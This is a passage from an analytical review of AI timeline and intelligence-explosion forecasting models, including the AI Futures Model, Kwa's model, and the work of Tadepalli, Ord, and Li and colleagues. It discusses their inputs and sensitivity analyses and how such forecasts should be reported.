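Kwa thought a forecast shouldn't depend so heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve, and built a smaller model without time horizons in about 15 hours. It keeps the Jones equation and has a single measure of automation, f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and C is computing power. When AI automates a fraction f of tasks, people do only the rest, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f), the same factor as at the low end of Davidson's range. At 99% automation, the factor is 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much research gains from labour and compute, respectively.

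The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute (C × S) rises. It approaches 100% but never reaches it, so this model has no Automated Coder. Kwa instead forecasts when f passes 99%. He also assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another and that progress isn't inherently superexponential. All three assumptions make the forecast more cautious. But he also lets computing power substitute more easily for labour, which makes the forecast less cautious.

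The median date is 2032. The two inputs that delay it most are the speed of automation and β, the rate at which software improvements get harder to find.

The speed of automation is the increase in effective compute that takes AI from 50% to 73% of research tasks. Kwa's range is about 4.5-fold to about 67-fold. Going from 50% to 99% would then take a thousandfold increase at the low value and an increase of about 240-million-fold at the high value. In Kwa's starting conditions, software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% would take less than three years at the low value and about seven and a half at the high value.

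β has a similar effect, because software efficiency has to rise so far. After a thousandfold improvement, keeping software growth at the same rate takes about eight times as much research if β is 0.3, and 1,000 times as much if β is 1. Even so, a β of 0.9 delays the median only to 2034. Getting past 2036 takes very slow automation, requiring a 37-fold increase or more between 50% and 73%, and Kwa thinks β would probably have to be high as well.

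The labour share, α / (α + ζ), is the weight of labour relative to computing power. The date barely changes across Kwa's range of 12% to 35%, even though automation works by multiplying labour, because labour and compute both grow enormously. If both grow 100-fold, research output rises by the same amount whatever the split. If labour grows 1,000-fold and compute 100-fold, and α + ζ is 0.9, output rises 81-fold with a 12% labour share and 130-fold with a 35% share. That difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

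This result would not hold if computing power stopped growing, because research would then depend on labour alone and the labour share would matter much more. The sensitivity analysis couldn't show this because only five of the eight inputs have ranges. Kwa gives single values for the growth of computing power, the growth of staff and the current rate of software progress, even though he names the measurement of software progress as one of the two main uncertainties. The spread of his dates is therefore too narrow, for the same reason that AI 2027's was.

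Lifland called the model's confidence in 99% automation before 2040 implausible, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain. The model is also hard to test against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The exercise does show that a forecast in the early 2030s requires fast growth in computing power and software and a fairly steep link between effective compute and automation, but not superexponential time horizons.

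Kwa also argued that recent levels of coding automation make the 2049 date unlikely. He assumed that AI sped up coding 1.6-fold in early 2026, which implies that it could do about 37.5% of the work, and that this share was at most 20% a year earlier. A curve steep enough to fit both figures reaches nearly full automation before about 2045, even if horizons grow exponentially. Lifland replied that there was too little evidence about the current speed-up to support such a narrow conclusion.

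### The 2026 revisions

The forecasters changed their inputs within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from early April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR published a new version of its measurements and newly tested systems continued the fast trend, Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

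This last change was a judgement, not a measurement, but it probably didn't cause most of the shift. Going from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at a constant four months per doubling, while his median moved by more than a year.

A reader asked what explained the remaining gap between the two forecasters. In the comments, Lifland answered with a small sensitivity analysis, putting his own values into Kokotajlo's version of the model (AI Futures Project):

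| Kokotajlo's model with | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| his own inputs | June 2028 |
| Lifland's doubling time (4.5 months, not 4) | October 2028 |
| also Lifland's required horizon (125 years, not 1) | December 2029 |

Lifland's full set of inputs gives November 2029, so two of the 33 inputs account for practically the whole difference between their models. Because he made the second change on top of the first, each input's share of the difference might be slightly different if the order were reversed. Going from a horizon of one year to one of 125 years requires seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The model adds only 14 months, because later doublings come faster.

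Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree mostly about what a time horizon means. Compared with Lifland, Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder can be less reliable and that the tasks it has to take over are shorter. Better measurements of time horizons won't settle this, because two people can agree completely about METR's measurements and still disagree about these requirements.

In August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo's central estimates are that current uplift is 2, that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess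 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from mid-August 2026.

The next table changes these inputs one at a time. The alternative values come from the update, except for the ten-month doubling time, which is twice Kokotajlo's estimate.

| Input changed | Months to Automated Coder | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift 4, as Anthropic staff reported | 13 | September 2027 |
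| Current uplift 1.04, Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 42 | early 2030 |
| Required uplift 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The required level now matters much less than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds about four months to the forecast. The weak points are the current uplift and its growth rate, both of which rest on poor evidence. METR's trial found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026, which may well be an overestimate.

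The growth rate depends on two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, which gave 1.25 and then 4. The first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Because the method extrapolates the excess over 1, small errors in the early figure can change the growth rate substantially. If the true value had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the initial excess would have been twice as large, and there would have been one fewer doubling between the surveys.

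Coding uplift also overstates how much research speeds up. METR (2026) calculates that if AI lets a researcher produce eight times as much code but doesn't help with anything else, research speeds up by a factor of 8^β, where β here is the share of time spent on coding. The speed-up is about 2.8 if that share is 50%, 1.9 if it is 30%, and 4.3 if it is 70%. An Automated Coder could therefore arrive well before research speeds up nearly as much as coding.

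The methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave quite similar dates for the Automated Coder. The forecasters found this encouraging, and it made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods use the same projections of computing power and staff, and the same people chose the inputs. They tried to choose them without looking at the results, although Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's output before setting his uplift inputs. They acknowledged that they might have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

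Readers also questioned the Automated Coder milestone. One argued that no company will ever have to choose between firing all its programmers and giving up AI, so people could dispute for a long time whether the milestone had been reached. Another asked how a large uplift for human programmers shows that AI could manage without them. Kokotajlo argues that AI will take on more and more of the work until none is left for humans, so uplift is a reasonable measure of how close that point is.

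### How the forecasts compare with 2026

AI has moved faster this year than the December 2025 inputs implied. At the time, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, but three months later he was using a shorter doubling time. Other forecasters also found that progress was faster than they had expected. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted what the 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, and by early March it considered that prediction clearly too conservative.

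The AI Futures Project also compares real events with the AI 2027 scenario. It estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's speed in April and at 70% to 90% in August. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. These percentages depend on which measures the project includes and how it averages them. Some of the scenario's 2026 predictions were wrong, including that China would merge its leading AI projects.

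Outsiders can already check one prediction from the August version of the model. It displays progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and started from a score of 161 rising by 15 points a year. That implies about 165 by November. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, which the trend would have reached in about June 2027. A single score can be off by several points; Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126, with a range from 121 to 130. But if Fable 5.2's range is that wide, even the bottom of it would be slightly ahead of the trend.

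Revenue, by contrast, has grown more slowly than forecast. The forecasters used a median growth rate of five to seven times a year for the leading company, expecting a slowdown from Anthropic's tenfold pace. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports growth of about 47% over the previous quarter, which would be about 4.7-fold over a year. One quarter is little evidence, and revenue depends on prices and chip supply as well as on AI capabilities. Still, a forecaster who relied on the revenue method alone would now have reason to expect a slightly later date.

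The forecast dates remain mostly untested. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update quotes the uplift part of Kokotajlo's forecast, which makes up about half of his total. It gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by November 2026, a 50% chance by October 2027 and a 90% chance by May 2031. No company appears to have reached the milestone yet, which was the likely outcome under the forecast. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a late arrival won't show that the model was wrong if governments or companies do slow it.

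Time horizons are becoming harder to use as an input. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected that by the end of 2026, 50% horizons would be years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, while 90% horizons on the same tasks would be closer to hours or days. On METR's old trend, the first figure would imply that the Automated Coder had already arrived, and the second that it was several years away. Longer tasks also cost METR more, because it has to pay people to do them, and Kokotajlo has worried that METR will stop measuring horizons by 2027.

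## Models of AI speeding up its own research

The AI Futures Model predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive, but how fast AI improves after that depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which makes AI better. A strong enough loop produces a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software, with computing power and human labour held fixed. The models of this loop are small, and their predictions change completely when one ratio crosses 1.

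### The threshold

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the Jones equation makes the growth rate of software efficiency, A, proportional to A^(λ−β). Written with the returns to software, r = λ/β, this becomes:

(dA/dt)/A = constant × A^(β(r−1))

The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

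If β is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, the time needed for ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000 times, depends heavily on r.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 121 months |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take only 46 months, so efficiency in the equation goes to infinity at a fixed date, a vertical asymptote. Modellers don't expect this to happen, and treat the date as the point by which the equation must have stopped describing the world. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and progress slows without ever stopping.

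Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how fast it accelerates depends on β(r−1). If r is 1.2 but β is 0.5, each doubling takes only 7% less time than the one before, and the asymptote moves from 46 months to 90.

Toby Ord's r in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, so its values aren't comparable with the returns to software, λ/β, unless β is 1. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns to software are 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1.

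### Estimates of the returns to software

Researchers cannot observe r directly, but if efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, they can estimate it from those two rates alone. The Jones equation implies that r is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from estimates of r that an explosion is plausible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then modeled the initial speed-up and how far software is from its limits. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for several fields of AI. Tadepalli compares these estimates with a new one and with the estimate for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues.

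| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

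Four of the six ranges include 1, and the other two start at 1 or just above it. The rows are also not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Besiroglu also co-wrote the chess estimate.

Changing the definition of research effort is enough to move r across the threshold of 1. Tadepalli divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by a staff growth rate of 0.86 at leading AI companies, which gives an r of 1.07. (These are continuous annual rates, so 0.69 means doubling every year.) Counting the computing power used for experiments as research effort raises the denominator to about 1.15 and lowers r to 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, so using them instead would give an r above 4.

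### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's task-based model splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The model doesn't assume that enough weak researchers can match a strong one.

Neither kind of progress can sustain an explosion alone. If AI becomes more efficient but takes on no new tasks, the tasks that only people can do hold everything up. With a share α of tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

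1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Setting σ to 0 gives the factor in Kwa's small model, and setting it to two thirds gives the upper end of Davidson's range. If AI instead takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover ever more work, and total research can't exceed what the people and the chips supply between them.

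An explosion therefore requires two ratios to exceed 1:

- efficiency returns: the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
- capability returns: the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research effort.

The smaller ratio replaces r in the growth formula, so fast progress in one part can't make up for slow progress in the other.

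Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizons. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and that the hours spent on long tasks follow a power law. With the central value for the exponent, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work. The calculation counts only part of the growth in horizons, because some of it came from larger training runs, which would not be available during an intelligence explosion.

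The calculation has six inputs:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold |
| Growth of research staff | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| Exponent of the task-length law | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
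| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

At the central values, the efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45, so both conditions hold. In 200,000 random draws from the ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence.

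The capability condition holds by a large margin partly because the central values for σ and the task-length exponent are both near the top of their ranges. Those values give capability returns of 3.45, whereas the typical draw had returns of 2.01. Lowering the exponent to 0.52 or σ to 0 cuts the returns to about 1.4, and lowering both cuts them to about 0.5. Varying one input at a time would therefore suggest that the condition is robust, although it fails when both inputs are low but still within their ranges.

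The exponent is also based on little data. Tadepalli fitted it to 15 tasks that took skilled people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while an AI research project can take months.

### Which input the answer rests on

Tadepalli then calculated first-order Sobol indices for the yes-or-no outcome, whether a draw produces an explosion.

| What the analyst learns exactly | Share of the variance removed |
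|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| Exponent of the task-length law | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software share of horizon growth | 1% |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 0% |
| All inputs except growth of efficiency, together | 24% |

The 45% for efficiency and the 24% for everything else add up to 69%. The remaining 31% is interaction between efficiency and the other inputs. For example, if efficiency grows at a rate of 0.9, the efficiency condition holds when research staff grow at 0.8 and fails when they grow at 1.0, so the analyst needs both numbers to tell whether it holds.

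An analyst who knew the other five inputs perfectly, but not efficiency growth, would therefore still face 76% of the original variance. Learning efficiency growth alone would leave 55%. For a yes-or-no question, this is like moving, on average, from about even odds to a probability of about 84% or 16%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

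Efficiency growth probably matters even more than the analysis suggests. The central rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates: 1.17 from the falling price of running open models, which gets half the weight, and 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 from studies of training. The 0.09 comes from a study that separated improvements that work at any scale from those that only help large models. It lies far below the range that Tadepalli sampled from, because that range reflects the uncertainty within each study but not the disagreement between them. The choice of weights also matters, since weighting all four estimates equally lowers the rate to 0.79 and the efficiency returns to 0.92, which is below the threshold.

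Some doubts concern the model's structure, so they don't appear in the table. The model includes computing power only as a means of running AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments can't stop an explosion. The share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the model can't describe fully automated research. It treats an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient worker, whereas in the AI Futures Model such judgement largely determines what happens after the Automated Coder.

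### Whether the loop sustains itself already

Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is strong enough now. Their loop has three links, and progress accelerates by itself if the product of their strengths is more than 1:

(returns to research) × (extra research from better AI) × (better AI from more efficient algorithms) > 1

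The returns to research are the same ratio as r. Cunningham and colleagues set them to 1, because algorithms and research effort each seem to have grown about threefold a year. For the last link, they measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. For the loop to be strong enough, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The loop would then have about 60% of the strength it needs, though they think it is getting stronger.

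This answer also depends on r. If r is above about 1.7, 9% per point is already enough. The estimate of 1.89 for language models would put the loop over the threshold today, assuming it rests on a comparable measure of research effort. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. There is some reason to suspect this, as Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% may also be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

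The structure differs from Tadepalli's in whether a strong link can make up for a weak one. It can when an analyst multiplies the links, but not when the analyst takes the smaller of two ratios. Better data on the inputs wouldn't show which structure is right.

Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that the strengths of the links will stay constant. AI may improve some parts of research much faster than others, such as those where it is easy to check whether a change worked. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run. Making one of them infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of the whole run, and progress would then slow to the pace of the other. They call the temporary speedup a growth spurt. Any measurement of the loop taken during the spurt would indicate that it was self-sustaining.

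### Close to the threshold

Near r = 1, small errors in r cause very large errors in the date. If A currently grows at a rate g, the equation reaches its asymptote after a time of 1/(β(r−1)g). *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, β is 1.01 and r is 1.386, which puts the asymptote about 17 months away. Changing only r gives the following dates.

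| r | Time to the asymptote |
|---|---|
| 1.386 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.001 | over 500 years |

Available data cannot distinguish an r of 1.1 from one of 1.01. Li and colleagues treat r as uncertain, using a published 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094, which matches Ho and Whitfill's estimate for computer vision. This gives about a 74% probability that r is above 1. If it is, an explosion is certain in the model. The median wait is then 17.3 months, but the expected wait is infinite, and the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7.4% chance of exceeding ten.

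The average wait is infinite because r may be only slightly above 1. For long waits, the chance of waiting more than t months is about 8.7/t, so a wait of more than 100 years has a probability of about 0.7%, and one of more than 1,000 years about 0.07%. Because waits ten times longer are about ten times less likely, each further tenfold increase in the wait adds about 20 months to the average, without limit.

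In this calculation, the average depends entirely on values of r that no measurement can distinguish from 1, while the median hardly depends on them. The result does not mean that an explosion will take forever, because computing power would not stay fixed for 1,000 years, and Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

Li and colleagues also study the case where r is known to be 1.386 but improvements, each doubling efficiency, arrive at random times. The wait then averages 19 months, and 90% of outcomes fall between about 10 and 32 months. Very long waits are extremely unlikely in this case, so the infinite average comes only from uncertainty about r.

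Watching the process wouldn't settle the matter quickly either. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows exactly how fast any acceleration would be. If r is 1.386, this observer needs eight or nine doublings to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate, and by then only about a tenth of the expected wait remains. If r is 1.1, their formula gives about 19 doublings, or a roughly 500,000-fold gain in efficiency. Real observers have worse data and don't know what acceleration to look for.

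### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

In the models so far, the growth rate of A is proportional to some power of A. Economists like this form because changing one exponent can produce slow, steady or accelerating growth. But it also means that any growth faster than exponential reaches a vertical asymptote, which Ord shows is not true of feedback loops in general.

His main example is

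dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which rises with A, so growth is faster than any exponential, but A doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Going from 10 to 100 takes the same time as going from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. An equation like this could hold if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Ord considers this a narrow possibility, because growth would no longer follow this pattern if ideas became modestly harder to find.

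In this example, when A is about 150, a 1% rise in A speeds up progress by 1.2%, exactly as in the power-law model with r at 1.2 and β at 1. An analyst who measured the loop then and applied the power-law model would calculate a date for an asymptote that doesn't exist. By the time A reached 22,000, the figure would have dropped to 1.1%. According to Ord, whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends on the whole curve, including levels of A that nobody has reached. Measurements over a limited period are therefore evidence about an explosion but can't confirm one or rule it out.

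Definitions also differ here. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining whenever the growth rate rises with A, so dA/dt = A log A qualifies. Tadepalli requires each 1% rise in A to raise the growth rate by a sustained percentage. Under A log A that percentage falls toward zero, so it would not count as an explosion, although growth accelerates forever.

Ord's second change concerns time. The Jones equation lets every improvement feed back into research instantly, but in practice a company has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that A can reach an asymptote only if infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.

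Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. All the rounds together then take two years, and an asymptote is possible even if each round adds only a fixed amount to A. If the second round instead takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote, however much each round adds. The same is true if rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, such as a week. Such a minimum seems likely. A new version of the software around a model might take seconds, but designing a better training run takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips could take decades.

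Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth would accelerate while AI speeds up each round of research from human to machine speed, then become exponential at the faster rate, and finally level off as AI approached some limit.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a different method. They find that no value of r produces an asymptote if improvements take a fixed time to deploy. With r at 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. That is still extraordinarily fast, so the delay removes the asymptote but does much less to reduce the danger. Ord makes the same point with a much milder case, in which AI makes research ten times faster with no acceleration after that. The world would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

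### Whether AI labour can replace computing power

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion. If new ideas need large experiments to test them, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting.

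*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how the threshold for r depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of computing, for instance through better choice of experiments, whereas below 1 the two mostly have to grow together.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
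|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1/(labour's share of research spending) |
| Below 1 | ideas get easier to find as software improves |

If computing takes two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill roughly assume, the middle row requires r to exceed 3, and no central estimate in the earlier table is that high. Under the condition in the bottom row, a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

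The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, the two are good substitutes. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible.

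They then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow with AI models, so the relevant quantity may be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the same data then give an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

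Neither estimate is solid, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing and assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. If the true fraction was constant but not a third, this would affect the estimates little, but if it changed over time, both could be distorted. The second estimate is especially sensitive to such changes because the assumption in effect holds the number of large experiments constant.

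The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing. Under an alternative method, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their estimates as qualitatively similar under this check, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. With a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could also be exactly 1.

An elasticity just below 1 rules out an endless explosion but may still allow a large burst of progress. If computing initially accounts for two thirds of research spending and the elasticity is 0.89, unlimited AI labour could raise effective research effort about 27-fold before the shortage of computing stopped further gains. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 1.5-fold. For concerns about the next few years, the size of this limit matters more than whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

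Eth and Davidson partly answer the objection. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from experiments on models of a given ability, but not if experiments have to keep pace with the largest model. In that case, better algorithms increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the largest model equally, and the number of large experiments stays the same. The strength of the answer therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models.

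AI companies are in the best position to measure how research progress depends on labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

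## How to report a result that depends on its inputs

AI forecasts will depend on guessed inputs until somebody runs experiments like these. Such a forecast is still useful if its author explains where the guesses came from, which ones most affect the result, and what the result means. Modellers in other fields have worked out most of the rules for doing this.

### Where each range comes from

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, tells analysts to document the source of every variation they test. According to GAO's *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis*, simply moving the inputs by a subjective plus or minus percentage "does not constitute a valid sensitivity analysis".

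Varying inputs by an arbitrary percentage ignores how wrong each one could be. When Bates moved Carlsmith's values by no more than 1%, the skew in the results vanished, but this showed only that tiny changes to the inputs have tiny effects. Nobody knows the chance of disempowerment to within 1%, and the reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.5% to 95%.

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a World Health Organization prediction of up to 190,000 COVID-19 deaths in Africa. That figure came from a scenario that raised ten uncertain probabilities by 10% each, as if all ten were equally uncertain.

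Tadepalli does better by including a table of each input's central value, range, distribution and source. For example, the range for the doubling time of time horizons is METR's 95% confidence interval. Readers can discover that the range for efficiency growth is too narrow only because the paper explains where that range came from.

GAO also tells analysts to always vary the inputs most likely to change, such as those they assumed for lack of knowledge or can't control. AI forecasters often break this rule, so their range of dates is too narrow. The AI 2027 model held a guess about doubling times constant, and Kwa's model did the same with the growth of computing power, which depends on chip makers and investors.

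Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer, who suggests that modellers avoid proper sensitivity analysis because the results may be inconveniently wide, and that some adjust the input ranges until the output looks better. In disputes over regulation, companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty while regulators tend to play it down. AI forecasts now feature in such disputes, so a range without a source will look suspicious even if its author chose it in good faith.

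### Moving inputs together and changing the equations

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and judged that 42% failed to explore combinations of inputs properly. Varying one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, where each input's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others, but only 7% of the papers clearly used a linear model.

Researchers in medicine and economics often run a Monte Carlo simulation to get the spread of results, then rank the inputs by varying them one at a time. Davidson did the same with the Full Takeoff Model, although he could have got a better ranking from the 10,000 runs he already had. For each input, he could have sorted the runs by its value and compared the takeoff speeds in the lowest and highest fifths.

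The other fault is to call an uncertainty analysis a sensitivity analysis, as 24 of the 280 papers did. Carlsmith describes his low-end and high-end calculations as "sensitivity tests", but he changed all six premises at once and reported only the total, so the tests don't show which premises matter most.

When inputs are correlated, the author also has to say how. Tadepalli draws all six inputs independently, on the grounds that they come from unrelated data. Independence is harder to defend when the inputs are one person's judgements. In Bates's survey, keeping each person's answers together nearly doubled the average risk. An author who can't measure the correlation should report the result both with and without it.

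Changing the input ranges cannot correct a wrong equation, so the author should run at least one model with a different structure. The 2020 manifesto by Saltelli and colleagues describes a study of how much land farmers will irrigate in future. The estimates varied more than fivefold when the researchers changed both the uncertain growth rates and the equation relating population to irrigated land. Similarly, when the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model, most of the resulting delay in its forecast came from changes to the equations.

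The project now has three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), each forecaster assigns weights to the methods so that the model can combine them. This is good practice, but Kwa's small model is a more independent check because somebody outside the project built it.

Adding detail to one model does not replace building another. The US Department of Energy's model of the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, and regulators wanted it to predict the site's safety over a million years. One key input, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of 1,000. Saltelli and colleagues argue that this uncertainty made the model's size irrelevant. The AI Futures Model, with 33 inputs, has a milder form of the problem, because Kokotajlo's and Lifland's values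 for the required time horizon differ by a factor of 125.

### Naming the average, the share and the conditions

Forecasters should report the whole distribution, or at least the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and specify whether any average they give is a mean, median or mode. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct articles in several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post. The articles had compared the mode of the old forecast, its most likely date, with medians from the new one.

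If a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its mode falls earlier than its median, so comparing an old mode with a new median makes the forecast seem to have moved later even if nothing has changed. The project conceded that it hadn't reported the old medians or the new mode very prominently.

The choice of summary matters just as much for risk estimates. Multiplying together each reviewer's probabilities for Carlsmith's premises gives ten estimates, with a median of about 3% and an arithmetic mean of about 10%. As in the dispute over Bates's 1.6%, the better summary depends on why the experts disagree, so an author who reports only one should say which it is and why they chose it.

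Reporting too many digits can also mislead. Early in the pandemic, modellers told the British government to expect 510,000 deaths if it did nothing. Varying just one parameter gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000.

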